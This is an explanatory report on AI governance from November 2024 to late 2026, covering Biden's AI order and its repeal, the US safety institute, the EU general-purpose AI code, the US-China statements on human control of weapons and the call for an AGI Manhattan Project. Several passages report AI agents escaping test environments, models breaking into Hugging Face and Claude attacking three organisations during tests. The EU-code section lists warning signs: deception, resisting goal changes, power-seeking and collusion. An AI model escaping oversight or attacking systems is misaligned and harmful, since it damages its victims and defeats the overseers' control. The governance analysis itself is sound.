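# AI governance in November 2024: Trump's election, the call for an AGI Manhattan Project and the first meeting of the AI safety institutes

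## Trump's election and the future of Biden's AI policies

Five events in November 2024 were important to how governments would handle advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Donald Trump won the US presidency on 5 November after promising to cancel Joe Biden's main executive order on AI. The European Union published the first draft of its code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. A commission that advises Congress called for a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence. The AI safety institutes of ten governments met as a network in San Francisco. The election made the results of the other four events less certain, because most of the American policies involved came from an administration with two months left in office.

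### What Biden had put in place

Congress had passed no general law on AI. Biden acted instead through executive orders, which are instructions to federal agencies that the next president can revoke without Congress. His main one was Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. Its most intrusive part for companies was section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023), in which Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, and told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers of the largest models. Companies had to disclose current and planned training, who held each model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. The dangers Biden named included help with biological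 weapons, the exploitation of software flaws, and self-replication.

Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. Developers can calculate this number, known as training compute, before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But compute is only a rough sign of capability, and developers keep learning to get more out of each operation, so Biden told Commerce to update the criteria regularly.

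The US AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested new models and studied their risks. It could not compel anyone to cooperate, but companies agreed to let it test their models before release. The department announced the institute a day after Biden's order but relied on powers it had long held, according to *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had campaigned to put the institute into law. The Washington Times (2024) made the common mistake of saying that the order created the institute.

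Biden's AI order only partly covered the Pentagon and the CIA, so in October 2024 he added a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, the memorandum was meant to speed up those agencies' adoption of trustworthy AI and required them to run pilot projects with frontier models, the most capable general models of the day. Cancelling the AI order would leave in place the controls on selling advanced AI chips to China, the first of which the Commerce Department had imposed in October 2022 under export law.

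### The result and Trump's record

Trump beat Vice President Kamala Harris by 312 electoral votes to 226, and Republicans won both houses of Congress. He had said little about AI during the campaign, but at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023 he told supporters, "I will cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order". He promised that on day one he would both do this and ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech. Columbia Journalism Review's *From ‘Mitigating Risks’ to Ensuring ‘Industry Leadership’* (2024) found it unclear which part of the order he considered censorship. In July 2024 the Republicans put the promise to cancel the order in their platform. They called the order "dangerous", said it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology", and offered in its place "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

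His first-term record was less clear. In 2019 he signed an order to reduce legal and regulatory barriers to AI. In late 2020 he signed another, which set principles for the government's use of AI and required agencies to report publicly on that use. Biden's officials built on the second order, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump promised to repeal Biden’s AI executive order*, and it was still in force when Trump won.

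### The order

Almost all forecasters expected Trump to repeal the order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told The Washington Times that he fully expected Trump to repeal and replace it. The law firm Mintz wrote in *AI Under a Second Trump Administration* that he would probably cancel most or all of it, possibly on his first day. Repeal was easy to predict because Trump had said during his campaign that he would do it on his first day.

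On 20 January 2025 Trump kept his pledge to revoke Executive Order 14110. The revocation is item (ggg) of a longer order, according to a note to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

People disagreed more about how much he had cancelled. The Council on Foreign Relations judged that the repeal had little substantive effect, because agencies had essentially finished the tasks Biden set them. That is true of the guidelines and reports, which had already been published, but less true of the reporting duties. In January 2024 Commerce had proposed a rule that would have made cloud companies report foreigners who trained large models on American computers, and in September it proposed another on frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the Biden administration finalised neither, so Trump's general freeze on new regulations stopped both. The original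 reporting threshold of 10^26 operations would have needed replacing anyway, since most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than that to train, according to the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

### What would replace it

Forecasts for Biden's AI policies differed. Mintz expected Trump to keep, and perhaps expand, the parts on national security and drop those on discrimination and bias. It also cited reports that some of Trump's allies were already drafting a replacement, under which agencies would review "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" and "industry-led agencies" would evaluate models. This would leave the industry largely to regulate itself.

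A former official of the first Trump White House told Nextgov/FCW to expect the new team to review the existing guidance piece by piece and decide what to keep. Susan Aaronson, a professor of international affairs, argued in Desmarais's *As Donald Trump's second administration begins to takes shape* that Trump could not do the same with the order itself. He would have to scrap all of it, and could then reintroduce parts under his own name.

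The most pessimistic view was about the government's own use of AI. Under Biden's order, the White House budget office had written rules requiring agencies to assess any AI system they used that could affect people's rights or safety. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Trump would remove those rules without replacing them, leaving "no protections at all". Robert Shea, formerly of the budget office, was less worried about a period without rules. He said agencies could keep following the Biden-era practices unless someone told them to stop.

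Trump signed the successor to Biden's AI order on 23 January 2025. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave three White House officials 180 days to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025). The same officials were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that hindered the new policy, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind those actions. The budget office had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on AI.

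Trump revoked Biden's order in full, as Aaronson had predicted. His administration then decided case by case what to do with the work produced under it, as the former official had expected. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies had predicted a turn away from Biden's anti-bias approach, and Trump's January order called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Venkatasubramanian's worst case did not happen, since Trump asked for revised rules and the budget office issued them in April 2025. The January order did not include the industry-led agencies proposed in the allies' draft. The platform had promised AI rooted in free speech and human flourishing, but the order mentioned only human flourishing.

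### Whether the institute would survive

Thierer called the future of the US AI Safety Institute unclear and noted that bills to establish it in law were pending. Two days after the election, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group worried about a hasty repeal, warned in *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024) that cancelling Biden's executive order could disrupt or even eliminate the institute's testing of models before release. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, told Desmarais that if the American institute closed, allies such as Britain and Canada could take over some of the research.

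Supporters of the US AI Safety Institute hoped Trump would keep it, and made their case at the San Francisco meeting in November. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, argued there that dangerous AI was in no party's interest. The supporters had some reason for optimism. Americans for Responsible Innovation counted more than 45 companies, universities and other groups that had backed a law to make the institute permanent, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon.

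The AI Safety Institute survived the repeal because it had a separate legal basis and the January order did not address it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, writing that week, made the best forecast of the institute's fate. It predicted that Trump would keep the institute in some form and at least give it a new name about innovation and American leadership. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

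In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that officials had for too long censored and regulated "under the guise of national security". The duties listed in the statement are less of a break with the past than his tone suggests. The centre lost the word "safety" from its name but stayed inside NIST. It would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangers to national security, with a focus on what Lutnick's department called demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its new tasks were to study Chinese and other foreign systems for hidden backdoors, and to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

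The testing expanded on 5 May 2026, when CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release, in some cases with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. Thierer, Strait and the Center for AI Policy had all wondered whether the testing would last, but none had suggested that Trump's officials would extend it.

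The centre has survived, but it is not strong. It changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, describes a body with no permanent head and $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Officials hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that a White House office had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's results, while others think that a line to the president could bring it influence and money. The Center for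 AI Policy had warned that repeal might end the institute. That did not happen, but its worry about the consistency and rigour of testing looks better founded in late 2026 than it did in the spring.

### The memorandum and the chips

Most forecasters expected the national security memorandum to outlast the order, because Trump shared the memorandum's goal of getting AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies. In July 2024, John Beieler, the intelligence agencies' AI chief, had already told The Washington Times that the agencies wanted common approaches that would hold up under the next administration. Mintz made a similar argument in November.

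Trump's first week in office proved them right, as he cancelled the order but not the memorandum, though he did put the memorandum up for review. The Council on Foreign Relations then described three possible outcomes of the review. Trump could keep most of Biden's AI policies but cut the reporting requirements, repeal them all and start again, or repeal them and let each agency set its own approach. The Council gave the memorandum as its example of a policy he might largely keep.

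Mintz expected Trump to extend Biden's chip controls, perhaps with tariffs as well, and Thierer expected an even stronger focus on using AI as an advantage over China. Both had good reason to, since Trump had said on a podcast in June 2024, "We have to take the lead over China." But Mintz's prediction was only partly right. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit within Biden's limits, then reversed the decision in July. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Mintz had assumed that a president who wanted to beat China would sell it fewer chips, which was not always true of Trump.

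### Musk and the other advisers

Observers disagreed about how Elon Musk would influence Trump's AI policy. He had strongly backed Trump's campaign, ran an AI company, and had warned for years that AI could be catastrophic. In 2024 he had supported California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required safety testing of the largest models had the governor not vetoed it. The Center for AI Policy therefore called him an important exception among Trump's technology allies, most of whom wanted as little regulation as possible. Americans for Responsible Innovation collected signatures for his appointment as the president's special adviser on AI. "There's no one better positioned," said its vice president, Satya Thallam. Others expected him to have the opposite influence. Columbia Journalism Review noted that he had recently attacked the guardrails on rival companies' models as "woke".

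The petition failed. Trump gave the AI job to David Sacks, a venture capitalist. Musk ran the government's cost-cutting drive until May 2025 and fell out publicly with the president the following month. J.D. Vance, the incoming vice president, turned out to be a better guide to policy. He had told a Senate committee in July 2024 that AI regulation could protect the big companies and keep out new ones. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he was still arguing for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

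### Self-policing in late 2026

Two documents prompted Vance's remarks on 29 September 2026. One was an executive order that changes what federal agencies call AI but not what companies may do with it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as replacing the term "artificial intelligence", and agencies must now write "super intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the legal definition stays the same and that old rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to propose a definition to Congress.

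The other document, an accord with the industry, had more to do with safety. After a series of reports about AI systems slipping out of their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk signed. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The one-page text has no penalties or timeline, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

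In November 2024 the Center for AI Policy wrote that self-regulation "through ad hoc voluntary commitments" could become the main way of governing AI in the United States. That is a fair description of the accord at the federal level. The Center dreaded this outcome, but its forecast was the most accurate of the broad ones. However, the government also took steps of its own in 2026. Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security at the start of June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) places the order in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill and OpenAI's own proposal for a federal framework. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials had not released it to the public.

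At the start of October Trump named the leaders of a new Super Intelligence Force: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's head of personnel. Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force's job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious groups and operators of critical infrastructure. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and it had no budget or statutory authority when he named its leaders.

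Ferguson does have such authority in his other post. Stan reports that Ferguson had already opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research non-profit, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. Ferguson was present when the two companies signed the accord. The accord carries no penalties, but an FTC investigation can end in a binding order. Such an investigation doesn't fit well with the hands-off presidency that most people forecast in 2024.

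## The first draft of the EU code for general-purpose AI

On 14 November, nine days after Trump's election, the European Commission published the first draft of a code of practice setting out how companies could follow the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. The draft brought the EU closer to enforcing binding rules on the kind of model that Biden had covered only by executive order. The Act had come into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for these models were due to apply a year later.

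### Why the law needed a code

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do a wide range of tasks and that other businesses can build into many products. Under Article 53, companies that provide such models in Europe must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and tell businesses that build on a model what it can and cannot do. They must also have a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

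Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the reporting threshold in Biden's order. A provider can contest this, and the Commission can designate models trained with less computation. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

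Article 55 leaves many details open, such as how much testing is enough. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that in EU product law, companies usually get such details from harmonised standards written by European standards bodies. No such standards existed for these models, so Article 56 required the AI Office to have codes of practice drawn up. Companies can choose whether to sign a code, but the legal duties it covers are compulsory, and a company that doesn't sign must prove its compliance some other way.

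### How the draft was made

The AI Office began work on the code on 30 September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, according to *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Lacourt, 2024). The participants divided into four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and governance inside companies. The office planned four rounds of drafting by April 2025.

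Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the draft. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, led the technical group, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the governance group. The chairs and vice-chairs drew on nearly 430 written submissions and a workshop with the model companies on 23 October. The working groups discussed the draft from 18 to 21 November and the plenary discussed it on 22 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Participants had until 28 November to comment.

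The chairs admitted that their 36-page draft was "light in detail". They had planned three levels of commitment: broad measures, more specific sub-measures, and key performance indicators that would show whether a company had done what it promised. Most of the indicators were missing because the drafters had run out of time.

### What the draft contained

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) has 22 measures. The first five apply to providers of all general-purpose models. Providers would document a model's architecture, its training data and how they tested it. Some details, such as computing power and energy use, would go only to regulators and not to the businesses building on the model.

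On copyright, companies would use only web crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages crawlers should not visit. They would take reasonable steps to avoid piracy sites, check the origin of datasets acquired from others, and publish the names of their crawlers.

The other 17 measures concern models with systemic risk. The drafters listed six risks that every provider of such a model would have to consider:

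- offensive cyber capabilities
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- the use of models to automate AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale illegal discrimination

The draft described loss of control in one vague line, as "issues related to the inability to control powerful autonomous" models, but gave it the same standing as weapons and cyberattacks. Elsewhere it listed warning signs a company should look for in a model, including a tendency to deceive, resistance to having its goals changed, power-seeking, collusion with other AI systems and the ability to self-replicate.

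Each company would write a Safety and Security Framework setting out its standing policy on systemic risk, and a Safety and Security Report on each model. It would make its board and an executive responsible for these risks, and tell employees about the AI Office's mailbox for whistleblowers once the office had set one up.

The drafters also listed more than 30 open questions, some of them basic. They asked what counts as a serious incident, how to define levels of severity, who was qualified to serve as an outside tester, and how a company could monitor a model after publishing its weights. They also asked how to treat AI-generated sexual images of children and non-consenting adults. Lawmakers later addressed those images outside the code by banning AI systems that generate them. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

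### One company's path through the draft

Suppose a company plans a model that will take 3.2 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the threshold. The company estimates this figure before training starts and notifies the AI Office. It also updates its framework and makes sure its evaluators are ready.

In the framework, the company describes how the model could cause each risk. For cyber offence, the model might find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks. The company chooses measurable signs of this ability and sorts them into tiers. It must regard at least one tier as intolerable without safeguards. It estimates when its models will show each sign, matches safeguards to the tiers, and states when it would stop development or withdraw a model.

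The draft suggests gathering evidence at regular milestones during training, for example at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If methods stay the same and the first check comes at 2 × 10^24 operations, the next two fall at 8 × 10^24 and at the end of the run. Evaluators must try hard to bring out everything the model can do, since a weak test would make the model look safer than it is.

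Suppose the final tests put the model in the intolerable tier for cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards, tests again and records both sets of results in its report. If the risk is still intolerable, the company has to stop unless it meets the conditions for proceeding in its own framework, which could include better safeguards or a cost-benefit analysis. This was a weakness, because the company would set the threshold for intolerable risk itself and could also write the exceptions.

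Outside experts would provide some check on that. The company would have to arrange enough independent testing before release, by the AI Office or other qualified evaluators, though the drafters had not settled when such testing was needed. Before putting the model on the market, the company would also have to send the AI Office the same report its own managers used. It would then publish the framework and report, with sensitive parts removed.

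After release, the company would repeat the main tests at least every six months and review its framework every year. If criminals used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the company would report the incident and any corrective measures without undue delay. It would also report near-misses, which Article 55 does not mention.

### Objections and later changes

Participants commented through the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), a form in which they were asked to rate individual measures. The arguments over the first draft continued through the second and third drafts, and the best-known public complaints date from early 2025.

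Technology companies mainly objected that the drafters were adding duties that lawmakers had left out. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, singled out external testing. Its objection had some merit, since Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not require outsiders to do it. The drafters kept external testing but added exemptions. They also dropped performance indicators. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains none and says not to expect any in the final version.

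This did not persuade Meta. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the final code contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*.

Rightsholders thought the copyright measures were too weak. Robots.txt works for someone who runs a website, but songwriters and photographers often have no say over the sites where their work appears. The first draft only required companies to make "best efforts" to respect other machine-readable signals. The final code is firmer about widely used signals of that kind, and it commits companies to a complaints channel for rightsholders, which the first draft only encouraged. But the drafters dropped the check on third-party datasets, one of the more useful measures for people whose work reached a developer indirectly. A coalition of rightsholders' organisations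 had already rejected the third draft in March 2025, arguing that having no code would be better.

Civil society groups had two complaints. First, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which track corporate lobbying, objected that model companies had separate meetings with the drafters. The case for these meetings, which began with the October workshop, was that these companies were the ones that would have to follow the code. The second complaint was about fundamental rights. The third draft moved discrimination from the compulsory list to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. The drafters partly reversed this in the final code, which requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks but does not put discrimination back on the compulsory list.

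### The final code

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, two months late, in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance.

| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model must assess | Six | Four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
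| Automated AI research | A risk of its own | Part of loss of control |
| Framework, and a report on each model | Required | Kept |
| Outside testing before release | Required, with the conditions unsettled | Kept, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified tester |
| Publication of frameworks and reports | In full, with redactions | Summaries only, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
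| Incident reports | "Without undue delay", near-misses included | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm; no separate reports on near-misses |
| Obeying robots.txt | Required | Kept |
| Telling the public how the company respects opt-outs from training | Required | Kept |
| Keeping sites that block AI crawlers visible in search | Required of search companies | Encouraged |
| Checks on third-party datasets | Required | Cut |
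| Performance indicators | Planned | Cut |

The core of the safety chapter survived nearly intact, and some of it became stricter. The drafters replaced the vague line on loss of control with a definition of it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also commits companies in many cases to using methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with simpler ones. The public lost the most, because it will see only summaries of documents that the first draft would have largely made public.

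### Who has signed

About 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier Commission list had 28, but the firms no longer listed are little known. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is still not on the list, and neither are the large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models anyone can download and run in Europe.

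### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules had applied for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request documents, get access to models for evaluation and require corrective action (WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Lawmakers postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems until December 2027 at the earliest, but did not change these powers.

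The AI Office has modest resources for its job. Two days before the powers took effect, the Commission presented an enforcement team of 38 people (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened the whistleblower channel that the first draft anticipated, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

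The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then, OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

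In October the Commission asked both companies how many break-ins there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) both reported a dispute over whether the Act covers these incidents. The argument against coverage is that the Act exempts research and the models escaped during tests. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. Officials could therefore treat the escapes as evidence of poor risk assessment without regulating the tests. That looks like the Commission's better argument, particularly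 against two companies that signed a code that lists loss of control as a risk. No court has ruled on it.

The Commission had not fined anyone by early December 2026. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had requested information and were assessing the two companies' replies.

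## The United States and China: the Lima nuclear statement and the call for an AGI Manhattan Project

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met for 90 minutes at a Pacific summit in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Three days later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) urged the United States to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks.

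### The Lima statement

In their readout (the summary a government publishes after a diplomatic meeting), White House officials wrote that Biden and Xi had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's foreign ministry included the same point in its own readout but gave much more space to Taiwan and the other "red lines" it warned Washington not to cross.

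China had never made this statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022, and in early May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match them. Later that month American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI. The Americans complained about China's misuse of the technology, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In July China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

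Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the Lima agreement an important first step towards dealing with a long-term strategic risk. That was fair, because the two governments had barely been discussing nuclear weapons and now had one sentence on the subject that both accepted.

The Lima statement's sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them, not the systems used to detect an attack. In September 1983 Soviet satellites wrongly reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm. If an AI system had assessed the satellite data instead and reported to commanders that the attack was almost certainly real, a human would still have decided whether to fire back, which is all the sentence requires. It would also allow AI to analyse intelligence or recommend a response. American policy since 2022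 is broader, because it keeps a human involved in actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision.

Biden and Xi also did not agree on a way to verify the promise. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to determine what role software plays in a command centre, and its owners could change it after the inspectors left.

### Trump and Xi in 2026

Trump and Xi went further at a summit in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also planned a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round due in November.

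The two governments' accounts of this deal differ only in what they call the technology. The White House announced that both sides would call it "super intelligence", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Treasury Secretary Bessent also planned to use the November talks to share methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

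Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, in which a human must be involved before either country launches a "major military operation". The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second might not, and Bessent did not explain what makes an operation major.

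China's account does not match either version. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This was a recommendation, not an announcement of an agreement, and the report does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. If Bessent is right, the Shenzhen understanding is much broader than the Lima statement, since it covers conventional weapons too. But the evidence for it is weaker, because it rests on an American minister's television interview, whereas both governments published the Lima commitment.

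### What the commission proposed

Congress created the USCC in 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security. The leaders of both parties in Congress appoint its 12 members, who can recommend laws but cannot make them. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

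The commissioners defined AGI as systems that at least equal people in every area of thinking, but also wrote that AGI would outdo "the sharpest human minds" at any task. A system that equalled people in every domain would meet the first half of this definition but fail the second, so Congress could not have told from the definition when the project had succeeded.

One of the two specific measures the commission named was to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to fund those contracts. Congress normally funds agencies a year at a time, which makes it risky for a company to build a data centre or power plant for a government customer. A multiyear contract reduces that risk.

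The other measure was to have the secretary of defense give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". This is the highest defence priority rating, and the Pentagon reserves it for a few programmes such as the Columbia-class nuclear submarine. If a manufacturer of electrical transformers had promised its next 50 units to a hospital and a commercial cloud company, and the AGI project then placed a DX order for 30, the manufacturer would have to fill that order before theirs. The rating would have done less to secure chips, because the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the best ones, and American priority orders do not bind factories in Taiwan.

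The recommendation included no budget, timetable or lead agency. It also included no measures for keeping the resulting system under control, a serious omission in a plan to build something better than people at every task.

All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. They were voting on the whole document, which also covers subjects such as import duties and Hong Kong, so the vote does not show how strongly each of them felt about AGI. They did agree that the call for an AGI Manhattan Project was one of the ten most important recommendations. The report came out two weeks after the election but was current only to 11 October, so it was not a response to Trump's victory.

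### The case for a government project

The main argument for the project, which commissioner Jacob Helberg made to Reuters, was that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. He also called energy a key bottleneck in training large models and suggested that the government could help by speeding up permits for data centres.

Helberg's practical point was good, but acting on it does not require a Manhattan Project. Trump ordered faster federal permits for data centres in July 2025 without a new law. The companies were not short of money either. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money.

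A better reason for a government project is that the state can protect research from foreign spies in ways that companies cannot. That would matter a great deal in a race, since stolen designs helped the Soviet Union test its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. But the commissioners did not list security among the project's measures.

### Whether China was racing

The case for urgency depended on what China was doing. Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was critical to take the Chinese extremely seriously. At the time he also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the US military. Trump later gave him a senior post at the State Department.

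Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, looked through the report's 793 pages, including the chapter on competition in emerging technologies, for evidence of such a race and found none. The commissioners mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending that the United States build it. They mentioned AI once in the introduction, listing it with chips, aviation, batteries and robotics among the industries in which China seeks self-sufficiency and global dominance.

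Lovely also found mistakes that suggested nobody with technical knowledge had checked the draft. The commissioners referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". Lovely compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. In fact the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

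To show what China did want, Lovely cited the AI plan its government published in 2017, which set the goals of leading the world in AI by 2030 and building an industry worth a trillion yuan. Lovely thought these were targets for ordinary industrial growth, since AGI would change the economy far more than that.

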